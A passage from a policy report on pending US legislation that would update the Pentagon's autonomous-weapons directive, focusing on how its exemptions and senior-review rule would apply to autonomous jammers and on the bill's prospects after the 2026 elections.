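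The draft would also make the existing senior review a legal requirement. Its effect on jammers would depend largely on how Congress treated the exemptions. If Congress copied the 2023 wording, it would write the confusing reference to the non-lethal weapons policy into law. If it left out the exemption for non-kinetic force, many autonomous jammers would need senior review for the first time. Liang's account does not mention electronic warfare.

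The House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed version on 5 June. It would instruct the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave more decisions to the department.

Neither version had become law by 17 November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a common bill. It described the bill's future as uncertain. Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill and military spending to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. A dispute over military spending could therefore delay the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons.

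The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee after the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. If the current Congress drops the rules he helped write, he will be well placed to propose them again.

Tan argues for a narrower remedy, updating the directive's definitions without replacing its whole approach. The public dispute has mostly concerned lethal force, and neither Gallego's letter nor the clause ordering the update mentions jamming. The department could fix the directive's problem with jammers fairly easily by stating whether a jamming pod is a weapon system, restoring the reference to electronic attack, and removing the condition that autonomous jammers follow a policy that excludes them.
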